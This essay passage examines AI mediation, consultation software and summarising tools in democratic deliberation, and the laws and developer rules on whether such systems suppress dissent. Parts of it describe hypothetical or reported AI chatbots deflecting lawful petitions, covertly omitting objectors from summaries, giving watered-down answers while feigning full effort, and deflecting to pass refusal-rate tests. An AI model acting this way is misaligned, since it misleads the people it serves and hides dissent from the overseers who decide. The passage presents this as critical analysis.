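The researchers trained some participants as mediators, offered them a bonus for good work, and compared their statements with the machine's first statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. They also preferred the revised statements to the first ones by about two to one.

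The discussions left groups less divided. On average, the gap between the percentage of a group who agreed with a proposal and the percentage who disagreed grew by about eight points. It did not grow when people only read one another's opinions.

The statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority view. On average, 29 per cent of a group started out in the minority. The researchers measured how far each statement leaned towards either side, and found that minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, while the minority grew in only 20 to 26 per cent. A dissenter could therefore see their objection in the final statement and still end up with fewer allies than before. This may be ordinary persuasion rather than absorption. The researchers found no sign that people had moved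 because the statements leaned towards the majority.

Participants in the experiments talked only to the machine, not to one another. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that this lets people speak frankly but may fail to build the trust and empathy that come from meeting in person. This separation also keeps objectors from getting to know one another, much as a private complaint line does. The experiments' outcomes had no consequences, and the paper leaves open whether people would take part in good faith if they did.

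Some critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a review of such systems, reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus. The machine selects the statement that the group will accept most readily. In a group where most people want a new road, "the road should be fair to everyone" will probably beat "do not build the road", even though it leaves the dispute unresolved. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can also say what people disagree about. An operator who cared about opposition could ask for every statement to include those disagreements.

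Minority objections could be more likely to disappear as a consultation grows. For 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues propose 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would write a statement for each table, combine the statements in groups of ten, and then combine the results. Suppose 240 residents oppose a proposed road and are spread evenly across the tables. Each table has two or three opponents, so if its statement gives only the majority view, all 100 statements will favour the road. If the same 240 people sat together, they would fill 24 tables and produce 24 statements against it. The proposal would let participants inspect the statements at every level, which would help them notice missing objections.

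Organizers can deliberately seat people who agree with one another together. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes a committee of randomly selected residents who distribute arts funding in Winterthur, Switzerland. Software first grouped people who had voted for similar projects, so that those with minority interests could find one another and develop their case, and then mixed the groups.

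### Friendly talk and fair treatment

Finding common ground may disadvantage the weaker side. In *The Irony of Harmony* (2009), Tamar Saguy, Nicole Tausch, John Dovidio and Felicia Pratto randomly divided students into two groups and let one group decide how to share out extra course credits. Beforehand, members of the two groups talked either about what they had in common or about their differences. Talking about what they had in common made the groups like each other more and led the group without power to expect a fairer share, but the group with power favoured itself just as much as it did after talking about differences.

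The same paper reports a survey of Arab citizens of Israel. Those who had more positive contact with Jews tended to see Jews as fairer, and those who saw Jews as fairer were less supportive of social change. The survey can't establish that contact caused this, but it suggests the effect isn't confined to students and course credits.

Later research mostly supports the idea that contact with a more powerful group reduces disadvantaged people's support for social change, but the effect is weak. Hässler and colleagues (2020) surveyed nearly 13,000 people in 69 countries and found that disadvantaged people who had more contact with the advantaged group generally supported social change less, though they were more willing to work for it alongside that group. A 2023 meta-analysis by Reimer and Sengupta found average correlations of only about −0.07 between contact and willingness to act collectively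 or support for policies to repair past injustice. Becker and colleagues (2013) found that friendly contact did not reduce people's interest in collective action if the advantaged person openly called the inequality unfair.

The worry that AI mediators have this effect is only a reasonable guess, because there appears to be no published test of it. The Habermas Machine experiments recorded whether people approved of a statement and whether their opinions changed, but not whether they expected better treatment or became less willing to protest. The effect might be weaker with a machine, since the participants don't meet and can't become friends. But the group statements emphasise common ground, as the conversations in Saguy and colleagues' experiment did. Researchers could repeat that experiment with an AI mediator and compare what the weaker group expects with what it receives.

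### Grouping views

On Polis, the best-known consultation platform, the convener (the organisation running the consultation) posts short statements, and participants vote agree, disagree or pass on them one at a time. Participants can also submit their own statements for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to anyone. Software then groups people who voted alike and shows what each group believes and what the groups agree on, without trying to write a single statement for everyone.

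Polis became well known in Taiwan after the Sunflower Movement of 2014, when students occupied the parliament over a trade deal with China. Volunteers who had supported the movement then helped create vTaiwan, a consultation process that brings together citizens, officials, experts and businesses. Yang and Bachmann report that it has engaged more than 200,000 people and contributed to 26 pieces of legislation.

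vTaiwan's most famous consultation was about Uber. Participants split into supporters of the taxi drivers and supporters of Uber, but both groups wanted proper insurance for passengers and proper licences for drivers. The government later adopted rules along these lines. The protesters' allies had gained some influence over policy, so the consultation did more than let people express their frustration. But the results do not bind the government, which can ignore a consensus it dislikes.

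To safeguard small groups, Polis looks for what its designers call group-informed consensus. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains this as a high estimated probability of approval both inside and outside any given group. If 900 people love a statement and a separate group of 100 hates it, the 100 can keep it from counting as a consensus, but only if the software identifies them as a group.

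Whether a consultation absorbs opposition depends partly on how its software processes votes. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then reduces each person's votes to a position on a two-dimensional map and divides the map into groups. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) argues that principal component analysis, which Polis uses to draw the map, isn't designed for data with only two values, such as agree and disagree, and that the grouping method can put people in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

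*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis consultations with at least 100 participants each. Polis can report two to five groups of participants, and it reported two in about three quarters of cases. It updates the groups as votes come in, starting from the previous result each time, so the final groups depend partly on earlier ones. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 consultations, usually to a larger one. Neither number is necessarily right, but where Polis reports two groups, there may have been a third, such as people who reject the whole plan, and the convener may never know.

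The order of the statements can matter too. For each statement, Polis calculates

importance = (1 − p) × (E + 1) × a

where p is the share of people who passed, a is the share who agreed, and E measures how strongly the statement separates the groups. Both shares include a small adjustment for statements with few votes. Polis multiplies the importance by a bonus for new statements and squares the result to get the statement's priority, which determines how likely it is to come up next.

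Suppose 30 people have voted on each of two statements and nobody has passed. Twenty-four agree that the council should publish the costs of a road, and six agree that it should not build the road. The adjusted shares who agree, a, are 25/32 and 7/32. If E, which is higher for statements that divide people, is the same for both, the first statement has (25/7)², or about 13, times the priority of the second. A higher E for the second statement would offset some of this. Gelauff found that a bug had switched off this prioritisation between March 2025 and July 2026, so every statement had the same priority. At other times the order could matter, because the typical participant in an open-ended consultation voted on only 15 per cent of the statements.

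The convener has more direct ways to exclude opposition. Conveners wrote a median of 23 statements before voting began. They could also reject participants' statements, and Polis does not tell participants what happened to theirs. Overall, conveners rejected nearly half of the statements participants submitted, although a few large consultations push that figure up.

Gelauff's data don't suggest that conveners generally rejected statements to remove dissent, although they could use rejection that way. When conveners rejected statements that already had at least ten votes, those statements had drawn more passes than similar ones that stayed up, but not significantly more disagreement, so many may just have been confusing or off topic. There is no such evidence for statements that conveners rejected before anyone could vote.

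### Summarising

Most government consultations still ask people to write in, and officials have to read the responses. The UK government's Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside the civil service, built a tool called Consult for this job. A language model reads the responses in batches, lists the themes it finds and merges similar ones. Officials check the list, and the model then assigns each response to one or more themes.

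In 2025 the Scottish Government tried using the AI tool Consult to sort more than 2,000 responses to a consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as lip fillers. Officials also sorted the responses, and the UK government said the results were nearly identical. Later that year the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. These figures come from the UK government, which built the tool.

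A tool can have high overall accuracy and still lose an objection. If it files 960 of 1,000 responses correctly but puts all 40 that make one particular objection under another theme, it is 96 per cent accurate, yet that objection is missing from the results. Merging themes is an obvious way to lose an objection. "Do not build the road" and "move the road away from my house" could both become "concerns about the road", although a new route would satisfy only the second person. Evaluators should therefore check accuracy for each theme, especially the small ones.

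Simple counting rules can also absorb opposition, even when the AI makes no mistake. Suppose a council asks for views on a planned road and receives 1,000 responses. Of these, 560 discuss the route, 200 discuss compensation and 240 reject the road, but 200 of the objectors sent the same campaign letter. The council's software counts identical letters once.

| Main point | People | Share of people | Different texts | Share of texts |
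|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | 560 | 56.0% | 560 | 69.9% |
| Compensation | 200 | 20.0% | 200 | 25.0% |
| Rejects the road | 240 | 24.0% | 41 | 5.1% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 801 | 100% |

If the summary covers only themes above 10 per cent, it will describe a public that wants to discuss the route and the compensation. The council could accurately announce that 95 per cent of the distinct responses did not reject the road, even though nearly a quarter of the people who wrote in did reject it.

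There are legitimate reasons to remove duplicates. A consultation gathers arguments and information rather than votes, and extra copies of a letter add no new arguments. Copies are also easy to fake, so without any check, whoever has the best software would seem to have the most support. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to a US regulator about internet rules had been fake.

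But campaign letters are also how people organise opposition in a consultation. The rule counts 40 objectors who wrote separately as 40 people, but 200 who sent a campaign letter as one. AI makes this even more arbitrary, because if each of the 200 asked a chatbot to reword the letter, the software would find 200 different texts and the objectors' share would return to 24 per cent. Software that also merged letters with similar meanings would prevent this, but it might merge letters from neighbours who had noticed the same problem independently.

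The council can avoid these problems by reporting both counts: "240 of the 1,000 people who responded rejected the road. They sent 41 different texts, one of them a campaign letter from 200 people." It should apply the 10 per cent threshold to people and use the different texts to list the arguments. It should also check that the senders exist and say how many it could confirm. It would be sensible to report outright rejection however rare it is, because people who accept the road have more reason than opponents to answer a question about how to build it.

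### Do AI summaries leave out minority views?

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test of how well 18 language models summarise people's opinions. The researchers collected opinions from 1,000 Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked each person whether they thought their view differed from most people's. After the models summarised the opinions, a separate model trained on people's ratings of summaries scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

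Every model represented self-described minorities less well. The gap reached 0.08 for tariffs and was about 0.02 for AI. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, and found average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. When they picked opinions at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the result wasn't caused by comparing a small group with a large one.

These gaps matter more than their size suggests, because the best and worst of the 18 models were only about 0.07 apart in overall quality. The scoring model is a bigger concern. Its scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's own ratings, and it might be worse at recognising an unusual opinion in a summary. These minorities also weren't necessarily opposing anything. Some who thought their view was unusual had only said that they weren't sure about tariffs, and one of the unusual opinions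 came from somebody who used AI to help ferment kombucha. The study is decent evidence that summaries cover uncommon views more thinly, but not that they remove opposition to a government's plan.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) also warns that a summary may depend on the order in which a model reads the contributions. The test of 18 models found that order had no meaningful effect.

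AI can also leave out people's views when it speaks for them. *DOCKET* (2026) compares AI-written feedback on proposed US federal rules with comments from the public. In the real comments, companies mostly raised costs, law firms raised the agency's legal authority, unions raised safety and individuals raised a wide range of concerns. The models couldn't reproduce this mix. Sixty per cent of their points were about procedure, compared with 16 per cent of those in the real comments, and only 0.8 per cent of the models' points drew on personal experience. An official who relied on such feedback would learn very little about how a rule would affect people's daily lives.

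The Habermas Machine did better at representing minorities, although the measurements aren't directly comparable. Its participants could also criticise the first statement, which a one-off summary doesn't allow. A council could publish a draft summary, ask respondents whether it represents their view and correct it before making the decision. The 200 people who sent the campaign letter would quickly notice that the draft had left them out.

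### Answering

Even if the summary of a consultation is perfect, the official who receives it may have already decided. On Active Citizen, the most popular answer usually guides the decision, but the city sometimes prefers a less popular one, and nobody outside the administration oversees how it interprets the votes. For some polls, Gritsenko and Indukaev found no recorded action years later. Some users told other researchers that the city was using the platform to legitimise decisions it had already made. This would be consultation at best on Arnstein's ladder of participation.

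Legal duties to consider responses can help, but officials can consider an objection and still reject it. AI can also write every objector a polite, detailed reply, but that is no evidence that the objection could have changed the decision. In a consultation on a planned road, a more useful reply would say what the council changed, which objections it rejected and why, and whether cancelling the road was ever possible. If it wasn't, the council should say so before asking for views, so that opponents can take their case to the press, the courts or the next election instead.

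In Winterthur in 2024, the 35 residents at the final meeting decided themselves how to divide 381,500 Swiss francs among 35 arts projects. They assigned half of the budget by discussion and half by the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the money to spend on projects they voted for. A minority can therefore fund a project that most people would never choose. This works for arts grants because a budget can be divided, but a council can't divide a decision about whether to build a road.

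### Why use AI at all?

Defenders of these tools argue that the alternative is often to hear almost nobody. Tessler and colleagues cite the American system for allocating donated kidneys, which patients and others thought was unfair to some groups. Public consultation led to a new system that doctors and patients widely praised, but the process took 20 years. Citizens' assemblies are also slow and expensive, and well-organised groups with time to spare can dominate other kinds of consultation.

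AI may also help people whom officials tend to ignore. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) points out that formal discussions favour reasoned argument over personal stories, and argues that language models could help people from marginalised groups put their experiences in terms that officials understand. A resident's angry message about a flooded cellar could become a clear point about drainage. In *DOCKET*, by contrast, personal experience nearly disappeared. Both can be true, because a person who asks for help describing an experience already has one, while the model has none of its own.

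Software that omits rare objections can also be used to find them. An official with 50,000 responses and two weeks might read a few hundred, and would probably miss a point that only 40 people made. A language model can read all of them and list every reason anyone gave for rejecting the plan, along with how many people gave it. Whether the decision-maker sees that list depends on what officials ask the software to produce.

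## What do laws and AI developers' own rules already forbid?

In England, a judge can cancel a council's decision if the councillors who made it never learned of the public's objections. Few other rules go as far against absorption, and this one covers only formal consultations. Three invented cases, all from a town with a polluting factory, show what the other rules add:

- A resident asks the town's AI chatbot for help organising a lawful petition against the factory. The chatbot sympathises and gives her the number of the complaints line.
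- A social media platform halves the ranking score of posts that invite people to a protest outside the factory, and tells nobody.
- The council consults on letting the factory expand. Of the 1,000 people who respond, 240 reject the expansion, but the AI summary that councillors read leaves them out.

### The duty to consider responses

English courts judge consultations by the Gunning principles, which come from a 1985 case about schools in the London borough of Brent. An authority must consult while its plans can still change, give people enough information and time to respond, and conscientiously take their responses into account before it decides. The UK Supreme Court endorsed the principles in 2014, when it ruled against Haringey council for consulting on a cut to council tax support without explaining that there were other ways to cover the shortfall.

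The factory summary would probably breach the duty of conscientious consideration. Councillors may rely on a summary instead of reading all 1,000 responses. But in a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava, the Court of Appeal refused to assume that a minister knows whatever the department's officials know. If a summary omits something the decision-maker had to consider, an official having read it doesn't make up for the omission. The challengers lost because the missing detail wasn't important enough, but an objection from nearly a quarter of respondents is far more important. In 2018 the High Court found the decision to close Wimbledon police station unlawful because the Mayor of London's policing office had not conscientiously considered a single response, from a resident named Paul Kohler.

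The same duty applies whether a person or a language model writes the summary, although there appears to be no reported judgment about an AI-written one. AI may make a breach harder to notice, because an official who reads a page of themes instead of hundreds of angry letters has no particular reason to look for more.

The principles protect objectors less than they might seem to. An authority that has no duty to consult, and has not promised to, can avoid them by not consulting anyone. Claimants usually have at most three months to go to court, and the judge must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same. This makes a remedy harder to get for people who oppose a plan that officials were always likely to approve.

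### The EU's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. To fall under the ban in Article 5, a system has to meet all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
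3. As a result, someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The town's chatbot probably does not meet the first condition. Giving someone the number of a complaints line is not deceptive if the line exists. Falsely telling the resident that petitions need a permit, or that the complaints line could close the factory, would be deceptive.

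Even then, she would have to meet the harm requirement. The Act's preamble refers in particular to important effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests, and losing the chance to organise a petition is not such an effect. Breathing polluted air could harm her health, but a lawyer would have to connect that harm to the chatbot's reply. Suppose the petition had a one in ten chance of getting the factory cleaned up. The reply deprived her of that chance, but nine times out of ten she would be breathing the same air with or without the petition, so it is hard to argue that the reply was reasonably likely to cause the harm.

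The feed raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. People who never see an invitation to a protest don't decide to stay home in any ordinary sense, so it is unclear whether the platform has distorted any decision.

The summary fits the Act better in one respect. It misleads the councillors, but the Act also counts harm to others, such as the factory's neighbours. But if the omission was an accident, the council could argue that nobody had used a purposefully manipulative technique.

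Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far the fines apply to its own public authorities, so a town hall may face a much smaller penalty or none. No published ruling appears to apply the ban to a case like any of these three.

The Act also permits high-risk systems under stricter conditions. These systems include AI meant to influence elections, referendums or how people vote. Petitions, protests and consultations are not listed, although they are most people's main ways to influence a decision between elections.

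### What platforms must disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates feeds much more directly. Platforms must explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main factors that determine what users see. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Each year they must assess the risks their systems pose to civic discourse, elections and fundamental rights, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

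A platform must also give users its reasons when it demotes a post for being illegal or for breaking the platform's rules. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court applied this requirement to shadow banning. X had restricted the visibility of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher who had posted about an EU proposal on child sexual abuse material. The court found that X had broken the Act by failing to explain the restriction properly.

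That ruling would help the factory protesters if the platform had classed their posts as a breach of its rules. It would help much less if the platform could describe the lower score as ordinary ranking, because the platform ranks every post and doesn't owe each author an explanation. The platform would still have to disclose its main ranking factors, but a line in its terms that hardly anyone would read, about showing "less content about local disputes", might be enough.

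The duty to assess risks to civic discourse is broader, and regulators have begun to use it. In April 2024 the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta, partly because it suspected that the company's policy of recommending less political content on Facebook and Instagram broke the rules on transparency and civic discourse. That policy was public, but investigators would have to discover a secret penalty for protest posts before they could act against it.

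The Act does not cover the other two cases. A town's chatbot answers one person at a time instead of publishing users' posts, and an internal summary for councillors is not a platform.

### What states have promised

Human rights treaties describe the problem better than the EU laws, but they are harder to enforce. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires governments to take measures to protect democratic processes, including people's "fair access to and participation in public debate" and their ability to form opinions freely. That wording could cover all three cases. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but each country chooses how to address the risks from other private companies. It therefore applies more directly to the town's chatbot and the council's summary than to the feed.

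But the convention only requires governments to adopt measures intended to achieve these aims. It binds only countries that ratify it, and those countries report to a conference of member governments, not to a court that could hear the resident's complaint.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, protects participation in public affairs and peaceful assembly. The UN Human Rights Committee interprets the treaty in general comments. In General Comment 25, from 1996, it recognised that citizens take part in public affairs through public debate, dialogue with their representatives and "their capacity to organize themselves". In General Comment 37, from 2020, it extended the protection of assemblies to planning them, publicising them and communicating online beforehand. It also asked states to make sure that internet companies do not unduly restrict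 assemblies.

A government that ordered the platform to hide the protest posts would struggle to defend itself under General Comment 37. The town's chatbot is a harder case. A state must not obstruct a peaceful assembly, but it doesn't have to supply a machine that writes leaflets, and the resident can still write her own.

In 1991 the Committee rejected a complaint from Mi'kmaq leaders whom Canada had not invited to its constitutional conferences on Indigenous rights. It held that people affected by a decision do not have an unconditional right to choose how they take part in it. The 240 objectors therefore have a weaker claim under the covenant than under English consultation law.

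### China's opposite duty

China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. As Liu and colleagues summarise them, China's 2023 rules for generative AI instead require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. A provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must also act against that user and report to the authorities. These terms are broad, so a cautious company has good reason to treat a lawful petition as a possible threat.

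The rules also limit how often a model may refuse. Under technical requirements published in 2024, a model being tested should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on a list it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those on a list it ought to answer. Deflection could be a convenient way to meet both targets, because a polite paragraph about citizens' rights and the proper channels contains nothing forbidden, and a simple count may not record it as a refusal. Nobody has shown that developers trained their models to deflect for this reason.

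These rules can affect people outside China. Liu and colleagues distinguish between restrictions in a company's own online service and restrictions trained into the model itself. Only the trained-in restrictions remain when someone downloads the model and runs it elsewhere. A European town hall that did this to get a cheap chatbot might then deflect petitioners even though nobody there chose to.

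### OpenAI's rules

Developers' policies can cover behaviour that no law forbids. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the company's intentions for its models, and one of its red lines is a commitment not to allow them to be used for "eroding participation in civic processes". On a generous reading, that commitment covers all three cases. OpenAI rewrote much of the document in October 2026, but Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who compared the two versions, found the red lines unchanged (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

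The new version also makes human agency one of five core values. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot that followed this principle would help the resident with her petition. But the new guidance on human agency consists of defaults. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that users and developers can change most of the rules, with firm limits only where people need protection.

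A town that builds its chatbot on OpenAI's technology counts as a developer. Developers' instructions outrank those of users, so the town could restrict its chatbot to individual complaints. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI justifies giving developers this much freedom by saying it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules will be "less competitive in an open market". This reasoning suits a town less well than a shop, because a resident who dislikes her town's chatbot can't take her complaint about the factory to another town's council. She can still ask ChatGPT for help with the petition.

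One of the Spec's own examples closely resembles Lakeville. A company tells its customer service chatbot that it can't give refunds, that it should use "empathetic language" when customers complain, and that it must keep the instruction about empathy secret. In the example, the model behaves correctly by telling a customer that it isn't authorised to give refunds, without revealing the other instructions. If the town used the same instructions but replaced refunds with action against the factory, it would have an official who is kind to every caller but can't do anything about the factory.

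Under the Spec, if instructions materially change the model's answer, it should avoid applying them in a way that deceives the user, unless the developer has marked them as confidential. The Spec is stricter about censorship required by law. When the model omits something to comply with local law, it must disclose what kind of information is missing and why. A town that prefers not to mention petitions has no equivalent duty to make its chatbot disclose the omission.

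The Spec also forbids the model to steer users towards "an agenda of its own", including by selective emphasis or by leaving out certain viewpoints, but the deflecting chatbot would be pursuing the town's agenda. OpenAI defends this general approach in *our approach to the model spec*, saying that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society. This is a serious argument because many people would not want an American company to decide how their council handles complaints. The drawback is that the model defers to whoever is paying for it, which in civic AI is usually the government.

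Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the October 2026 text in which a user might later regret sending an angry email, and the model can help that person reflect first. The model must not treat its guess about what people will eventually want as a decision they have already made. This is sensible advice for an email to a colleague, but anger in a message to the mayor about poisoned air may be entirely justified. A chatbot that gently suggests waiting until tomorrow in thousands of such conversations could absorb dissent without anyone intending it.

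### Rules that could catch the organiser instead

OpenAI's ban on political manipulation mostly concerns messages to the public. Its 2025 Model Spec forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, and developers cannot override this. For example, the model should decline to write posts that stir up anti-government feeling among 18-to-25-year-olds in Britain by playing on their economic worries. The Spec allows political content for a broad audience.

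This rule could stop an organiser from getting one leaflet for young parents near the factory and another for pensioners, depending on how strictly the model applies the word "manipulate". It probably wouldn't stop the chatbot that calms those same parents down, because that chatbot treats everyone alike and never mentions politics.

OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies, which bind its customers, ban "demobilization activities". Taken literally, that phrase describes what all three systems do. But it comes at the end of a list about campaigning, lobbying and election interference, so OpenAI may have meant only efforts to stop people voting. The same list bans lobbying, which could include a residents' group writing to councillors.

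For the feed, a model may receive very little information. A platform could send it one post at a time and ask only whether the post invites people to an event. The answer is harmless in itself, and nothing in the request shows whether the platform will use it to promote the event or hide it. OpenAI could find out by investigating the customer, but it has no control over a platform that trains its own model, as the largest ones can.

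Even a fair default may not help objectors much. Unless told otherwise, the model should describe significant views fairly and give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. The 240 people who reject the factory's expansion should then get roughly a quarter of the council's summary, but an objection from four people might get nothing, even if it's the only one that identifies a legal obstacle. The council can also change the default by ordering a summary of how, rather than whether, to expand. The Spec's protections for users would not help the objectors, because the user is the official who reads the summary.

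A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published rules. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79 per cent of the time on average, but did worse at avoiding political manipulation. Those models are now old, but according to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its current models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec either.

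### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its model, Claude, to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, since people seizing power have historically needed many others to cooperate. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether those involved remain accountable, and whether they act openly.

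A secret order to bury protest posts does badly on all of these criteria. But if a town asked Claude to give people the number of a complaints line, the request would not look much like an attempt to seize power, and Claude would probably see nothing wrong with it. Absorbing dissent usually consists of small acts like this, each of which can be defended.

Anthropic's honesty rules are more useful here. A business or government can restrict what Claude helps with, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. It also shouldn't give a watered-down answer while pretending to do its best. Under these rules, the town's chatbot could decline to help with the petition, but it would have to tell the resident that it was declining.

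In the council's summary, Claude should avoid creating a false impression through selective emphasis. Omitting 240 objectors would create one if the page were headed "What residents think", but not if it were headed "Suggestions for the expansion".

Anthropic's usage policy separately bans customers from censoring content on behalf of a government. The company can relax parts of the policy for selected government agencies, for example to allow foreign intelligence analysis, but it kept the ban on censorship when it announced these exceptions in 2024. Using Claude to find the protest posts would break the policy if a government had asked the platform to hide them, but the ban on government censorship would not apply if the platform acted on its own initiative. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, not all of those it trains for special purposes.

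### Who could enforce any of this?

Most of these rules depend on somebody noticing a breach and having the right to do something about it.

| Rule | Who can start a case | What they would have to discover |
|---|---|---|
| Gunning principles | Someone with a sufficient interest, in court | The summary left out their objection |
| EU AI Act | Anyone, by complaining to a national authority | The chatbot deceived people, and serious harm was likely to follow |
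| Digital Services Act | A user, through the platform, a regulator or a court | The platform reduced the reach of their post |
| UN covenant | People in countries that accept individual complaints, usually after trying the national courts | The state was responsible |
| Developers' policies | The developer | What the customer instructed the model to do |

The objectors have the best chance of discovering what happened, because they know what they wrote and can often get the summary. The protesters know only that few people came. The resident with the petition may have no idea that anything happened. Liu and colleagues point out that outsiders can find and count deleted posts, while only the user who asked sees a model's refusal. Even that user may not recognise a deflection. The resident also has no right to make OpenAI or Anthropic enforce its policy against the town.

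Greater honesty would solve only part of this. Suppose the chatbot tells users that it handles only individual complaints, the platform discloses that it shows fewer posts about local disputes, and the council reports all 240 objections, considers them properly and approves the expansion. It would be hard to show that any of the three had broken a rule. The objectors would have lost in public, but they would know how many they were and could try to vote the councillors out. The people who wanted a petition or a protest, however, might never find out how many of their neighbours would have joined them, and none of these laws or policies entitles them to know.

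## Which behaviours should be ruled out for AI in civic settings?

A law against "absorbing dissent" would be nearly useless, because officials couldn't tell in advance what it forbade and outsiders couldn't prove a breach. A workable rule forbids behaviour that people can check for without guessing at anyone's motives. Seven behaviours are good candidates for such rules in civic AI, meaning AI used between the public and those who govern. Public bodies and campaigners have adopted or proposed rules against some of them. Rules against the others are untested proposals based on how complaint systems, chatbots, feeds and consultations work.

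### Calling a reply a remedy

A civic AI system must not close a complaint or describe it as resolved just because someone has replied or a deadline has passed. The record must show whether officials fixed the problem, refused to fix it or have not decided yet.

*Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (2025) studies an American city's chatbot for non-emergency problems. In it, an official describes how the city's software closes chatbot cases at a set deadline, even if nobody has dealt with them. A resident who sees "closed" may assume that a repair crew has come. The case also drops out of the backlog that might have embarrassed the department.

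Parts of this rule already exist. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* of EWOSA, South Australia's energy and water ombudsman, allows AI to comment on the paperwork for closing a case but not to decide whether to close it. In India, officials who close a pensioner's complaint about missing money are supposed to enter the payment's reference number, so a reply without a payment shouldn't be enough to close the complaint.

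Someone outside the department could test compliance by phoning a random sample of people whose complaints it has closed and asking whether the problem is gone. India's national complaints portal has a call centre that contacts people after their complaints are closed, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. The bureau also reports that ministries cut their average handling time from 157 days in 2014 to 15 in 2025, but this doesn't show whether people got remedies sooner or just replies.

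When a demand can't be met, such as one for an underground station near every home, the rule lets officials refuse, give a reason and close the file. The complainant then knows to try elsewhere. A harder problem is that officials can rewrite the demand. If a resident wants a smell to stop and officials log this as "requested an inspection", any inspection counts as a fix. The record should therefore use the complainant's own words.

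### Hiding that others have complained

If a system groups a person's complaint with others, it must not hide from the person who complained that other people have complained about the same thing, or roughly how many, unless disclosure would identify or endanger someone.

No public body appears to have adopted a rule like this. Such a rule would help the 300 buyers of unfinished flats who each called the hotline. An auditor with access to the hotline's groups could check what their members learned. If no auditor has access, volunteers who share a grievance could each complain and compare the replies.

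Privacy is a serious objection, because even a count of complaints can expose someone. If a landlord sees the total for a building rise from four to five the morning after an argument with a tenant, the landlord can guess who complained. The hotline could reduce this risk by rounding the numbers, updating them once a month and publishing none below ten.

Names require consent, so the hotline could ask each complainant whether it may pass their contact details to others who have also agreed. If a fifth of the 300 buyers said yes, 60 people could contact one another, and nobody else's name would get out. But a police officer or an employee of the developer could file a complaint to get access to the list. Where protesters go to prison, it would be safer to release only the number of complainants.

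In England and Wales, people can also combine their grievances through certain organisations, which can bring a "super-complaint" about policing on their behalf. *Safe to share?* (2020), a report by the police inspectorate HMICFRS, responds to a super-complaint from the campaign groups Liberty and Southall Black Sisters about police passing migrant victims' data to immigration enforcement. No victim had to complain herself, but the response took two years, and a super-complaint doesn't put the people affected in touch with one another.

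### Steering people away from organising

When someone asks for help with lawful, peaceful organising, a civic AI system must help or openly decline. It must not discourage them or offer an official channel as a substitute. When it lists ways to deal with a grievance that others may share, it must include collective action.

This rule targets deflections like Kimi's reply about the Chinese petition. Auditors could check for them using pairs of requests that differ only in whether the user wants to act alone or with others.

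The rule allows a council's chatbot to decline all campaign work, provided that it declines openly and treats every side alike. A council might prefer this because it thinks that its chatbot should be neutral and that taxpayers shouldn't pay for help with campaigns against the council. But if the chatbot will draft a petition to protect jobs at the factory, it must also draft one to close the factory. Helping both sides would usually be better than helping neither, because the council already has a press office and a new residents' group has no equivalent. A council can help both groups with leaflets without endorsing either, just as it can lend both its meeting room.

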